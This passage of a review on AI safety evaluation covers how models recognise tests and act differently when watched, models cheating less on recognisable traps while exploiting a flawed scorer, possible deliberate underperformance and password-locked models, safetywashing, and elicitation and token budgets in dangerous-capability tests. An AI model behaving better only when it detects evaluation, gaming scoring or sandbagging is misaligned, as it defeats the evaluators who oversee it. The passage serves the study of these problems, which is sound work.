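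These are also the only two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test. That training may have made the scenarios easier to recognise, but it can't be the main cause of the wider trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for later models. An automated review of Claude Mythos 5.2's internals concluded that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

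A model's written reasoning does not show everything it has recognised. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded the internal activity of six open-weight models on 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference gave them a direction in each network's activity that they could use as a detector.

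In each model's best layer, the detector ranked a real conversation above a test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the detector's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention it. The detector is far from reliable, so its errors may explain some of this mismatch.

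In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add optional notes called type hints to their code more often in tests than in ordinary use, so they knew in advance that the models behaved differently in tests. After they removed every detected mention of a test from one model's reasoning, it still used type hints 7% more in tests. In a second, smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3%.

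### How much recognition changes the results

Anthropic tried suppressing a model's recognition that it was being tested. In a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, it reports weakening an internal signal that separates tests from conversations, apparently in Claude Opus 4.6. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. It misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without any such intervention, but less than Sonnet 4.5.

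Opus 4.6 kept some of its advantage over Sonnet 4.5 even with the signal weakened, which is encouraging for the newer training. But Haiku 4.5, which had also trained on scenarios like the test, did better than the altered Opus 4.6, so the ranking does not closely match the training method.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that in all experiments of this kind, the internal signal for "this is a test" may overlap with the one for refusing a request. Weakening the test signal could then directly make a model misbehave, whether or not it believed it was being tested. Anthropic found that random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, which rules out general damage to the network as the explanation but does not rule out this overlap.

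Experiments that change only the text avoid the problem, and their results vary. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) removed the sentence in which a model wrote that it was being tested, then let the model continue from there. In the most closely matched comparison, keeping the sentence raised the refusal rate by 3.94 percentage points when the model had taken the test to be about safety. When it had taken the test to be about capabilities, the difference was 0.77 points, too small to distinguish from chance. These figures may understate the effect of recognition, since a model can still recognise a test after the sentence is removed.

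peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a much larger effect. The experiment gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

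Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of attempts across a set of such traps, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flawed scoring program on an ordinary programming task. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5, and that its large improvement is limited to recognisable traps. The work took only a couple of days and is tentative, but the results are what one would expect from a model that had learned the test.

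Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. During long tasks, the models had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use.

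This seems to have happened because the models misjudged what the tests were for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect objective. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was being evaluated, its success rate did not change significantly. Telling it the correct objective raised the rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it.

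This helps reconcile the other results. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour gave a strong hint about the objective by stating that the benchmark measured behaviour. In the refusal experiment, too, there was an effect only when the model thought the test was about safety. How often a model mentions being tested is therefore a poor guide to how far its score is off, or in which direction.

One remedy is to make the test as close as possible to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, takes the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model continue them. The model then has little to recognise as a test, and the test covers problems that nobody thought to write a scenario for. The method is less suited to extreme situations such as the blackmail scenario, because few real conversations contain them.

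### Safetywashing

Developers can also make the opposite mistake, crediting their safety work for a higher safety score when the model has only become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often this could happen.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A standard technique, principal component analysis, combined these into the single weighted total that best separates the models, and this total captured 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated, for each safety benchmark,

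capabilities correlation = rank correlation between the models' capability totals and their safety scores

A correlation of 100% means the models rank in the same order on both scores, 0% means the two orders are unrelated, and −100% means they are reversed. If four models rank in the same order on both except that the last two swap places, the correlation is 80%. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark above that level behaves much like another capability test. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low.

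| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round refusals | −31.4% |
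| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful ways to win text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Higher scores always mean safer behaviour, so the negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. Around half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked general capability. These mostly test whether a model knows the right answer. Tests of what a model tends to do, such as flattering the user, often did not track capability as closely.

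The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that always gives 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the second scores better only because it is right more often. In chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

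A property can matter even if it correlates highly with capability, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should then work on problems that more capable models won't solve by themselves. They object to presenting the gain as the result of safety work.

The case is weaker for some benchmarks than for others. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, has a 77.7% correlation with capability, but it was designed partly for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from an AI that knows more than they do. A model's own accuracy on the questions rises with its capability but doesn't show whether a method of supervision works. Companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, and a correlation across 26 models can't separate the effects of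 the two.

The simplest defence is to compare versions of the same model with and without the safety training, so that general capability can't explain much of the difference. The OpenAI and Apollo study did this, as did Kutasov and colleagues. Ren and colleagues think this convention is too weak to rely on, because once a benchmark becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise the score in any way they can.

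The correlations come from models from 2024 and earlier, and evaluation awareness could have changed them since. Heidari and colleagues cite evidence that awareness grows with model size. If larger models more often recognise tests of flattery or harmful behaviour and work out what the examiners want, their scores on those tests could start to rise with capability too, even if their behaviour with ordinary users doesn't change.

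## Dangerous-capability tests, where special help is allowed

Some safety tests measure what harm someone could deliberately do with a model, such as breaking into a computer network. In these tests a low score is reassuring, so special help affects the evidence differently.

Task-specific help weakens a developer's claim that a model has become more capable in general, because the help may have produced the score. But leaving out such help weakens a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, because a determined user would write better prompts, connect the model to tools and try again after each failure. If the evaluators did none of this, the model's failure in their test is weak evidence that the user would fail too. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it, so a conclusion drawn from the plain test could have been very wrong.

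Developers' incentives are also reversed. They benefit from giving a model too much help on a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, but too little in a dangerous-capability test, because a low score there makes the model easier to release.

### One model with two scores

Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of dangerous tasks with a single attempt and a plain harness, but 40% with many attempts and a harness built for those tasks.

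The 40% is the better figure for deciding whether the model is too weak to help a skilled and well-funded group. If a company had promised to add safeguards once a model could solve 30% of these tasks, it would be wrong to omit them because of the 10% result. The 10% is more useful for comparing the model with its predecessor, provided the evaluators tested both in the same way. Neither figure measures what an ordinary user would achieve. The 10% is probably closer, but ordinary users can also try more than once.

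The two scores don't show how much the harness contributed, either. If the model had an independent 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt, five attempts with the plain harness would solve about 41% of the tasks (1 − 0.9⁵). If it solved only the same tenth of the tasks every time, extra attempts would add nothing, and the whole gain would come from the harness. To find out, evaluators need to run the extra attempts with the plain harness as well.

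Extra attempts also help less if nobody can tell which one succeeded. Success is obvious in a security exercise where the model has to find a hidden string of text, but a user with 20 different answers to a difficult medical question still has to choose one.

### How evaluators bring out a model's abilities

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get the best performance a model is capable of. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists common techniques. Evaluators can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line, generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and report techniques that didn't work. It acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft, and that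 methods often don't transfer well to other models and tasks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, also recommends fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on selected examples. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) sorts a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would probably change. Evaluators should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.
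- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to overcome them on a set of practice tasks, but leave any that occur in the final test.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on one task but might do harm on others. For example, an agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of budget. Evaluators may fix these in the final test.

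The fix for a trade-off is often a domain-specific hack. METR allows such hacks because the test is supposed to show whether the model can do these particular tasks.

Under the guidelines, evaluators improve the harness on the practice tasks but still take the score from held-out test tasks. Unusually, the concern with overfitting is that a harness that fits the practice tasks too closely may do worse on the test tasks and so hide some of the model's ability. If evaluators suspect this, METR advises them to test a less specialised agent too.

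The guidelines also include checks for deliberately low scores. If the score falls significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. It also suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which developers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation is good enough, the lock should make no difference to the score. This check matters more now that models often recognise tests, because a model could also deliberately underperform without a password lock.

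At the end, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to show that no such way exists, which would be nearly impossible. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used them for a full evaluation when it published them.

### The value of enhancements in training compute

In the early years of language models, enhancements of this kind could make a small model perform like a much larger one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured them by how much extra training would have had the same effect:

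compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the amount that would have produced the same score without the enhancement. One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power. The gain on those questions was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% as much computing power as the original training.

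These are some of their other estimates:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Rating 100 solutions and submitting the best | more than 26 on a maths benchmark | 200 times |
| Choosing among thousands of candidate programs | about 6 on a coding benchmark | less than 2 times |

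Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They took the figures from other researchers' papers instead of running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also warned that most enhancements help only in particular areas, while more training tends to help everywhere. The estimates may be too high for current models, since some of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, are now built in.

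MIRI's later *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* considers only the computing power spent while a model is in use. It estimates that a model needs roughly 25 times (10^1.4) as much computing power during use to match one trained with ten times as much. Performance stops rising after a certain number of tokens, and the best results still need both a large model and a lot of computing power during use.

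### Larger budgets and repeated answers

The effect of a larger budget depends heavily on the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The models used the same simple harness and made ten attempts at each task. They could keep submitting new answers during an attempt, and in half of the attempts they got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

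These are the average gains in percentage points, except that the budget gain for HealthBench uses the benchmark's own point scale:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Extended budget, tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
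| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains can't be added together because they overlap, as each new answer also uses tokens. The FrontierMath figures are especially uncertain because they come from only 12 problems.

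The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answer was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Even without this feedback, the scoring counted an attempt as solved if any of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The higher scores therefore apply to a user who can recognise a correct answer, an assumption that is realistic for some dangerous tasks but not others.

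The token budget greatly affects results in tests of hacking ability. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger budget cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, so the price would deter few serious attackers.

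Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

More tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model hit its token limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of security exercises, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending, but on a benchmark of defensive security work the most expensive runs did not necessarily do best. Evaluators therefore need to plot the score against the budget, because a score that is still rising when the test stops understates what the model can do.

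### METR's time horizon

Safety evaluators often want to know how long a task a model can complete on its own, because a model that can handle only short tasks needs a capable person to do the rest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon for this purpose. METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them. It then had AI agents try the same tasks and fitted a curve that relates their success rate to the human time:

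chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) concludes that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

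Critics have asked whether METR underestimates models by using plain, general-purpose harnesses. In February, METR (2026) compared its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. It resampled the results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens with Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

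Claude Code and Codex are designed mainly to work with a person, which may have hurt their performance. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering to make further changes, although there was no user. METR's plain harnesses also supplied the tools and context the tasks required, whereas the first official ARC-AGI-3 setup gave models no tools and discarded their reasoning after every move. An elaborate harness probably adds much less when the plain one is already adequate.

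AISI found a much larger effect in cybersecurity. It measures this with an 80% time horizon, the length of task on which a model succeeds four times out of five. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. According to AISI, this happens because tasks that take people longer also require more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

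Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the past year, it made the trend about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

Time horizons are also uncertain for reasons other than help and budgets. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is therefore firmer evidence than any single horizon, even though decisions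 about releasing a model usually depend on a single horizon.

### Safety margins

Even a score obtained with heavy elicitation is only a lower bound on what a model can do. The model that reached 40% in the example might reach 60% next month if another team finds a better harness. If the company had already released the model's weights, it could not take them back.

Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer, with protections in place before a model reaches the level evaluators consider dangerous. Developers' thresholds can include such a margin. Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning threshold for models that could speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already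 crossed this threshold. METR had seen extensive non-public data, so the disagreement suggests that measuring a model against such a threshold is hard even with good access.

Evaluators also use time horizons in these judgements. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range of 75 minutes to almost six hours. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor, partly because the horizon fit the existing trend and partly because nothing critical about the model's design or training had changed. A conclusion based on several pieces of evidence like these is safer than one that depends entirely on a model failing a test.

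### Help that most users don't have

Heavy elicitation can also produce a score that exaggerates the danger. Experts may spend weeks on a harness that an amateur could not build. If they write the method for solving the task into it, part of the score measures their knowledge. AISI recommends matching the elicitation to kinds of attacker, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A score from a team of specialists with a large budget is appropriate for assessing the threat from a government, but is little use for assessing the threat from a teenager with a chatbot subscription.

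Scores can also be too high because the model has memorised a task's solution or because a bug awards points for a wrong answer. METR's guidelines let evaluators exclude a task the model has memorised, but only with specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a known solution. If a surprisingly high score were enough, a developer could dismiss any worrying result as memorisation.

Success on well-defined tasks may also overstate what a model can do in messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google observed when their own staff used AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of everyday performance. It is less reassuring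 about misuse, because an attacker can choose the tasks that models do best.

Experiments with people can measure more directly how much a model helps its user. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on a harmless task, so it doesn't show how much either would help an attacker. To measure that, evaluators could give a safe stand-in for a dangerous task to people with the skills of a likely attacker, and let only some of them use the model.
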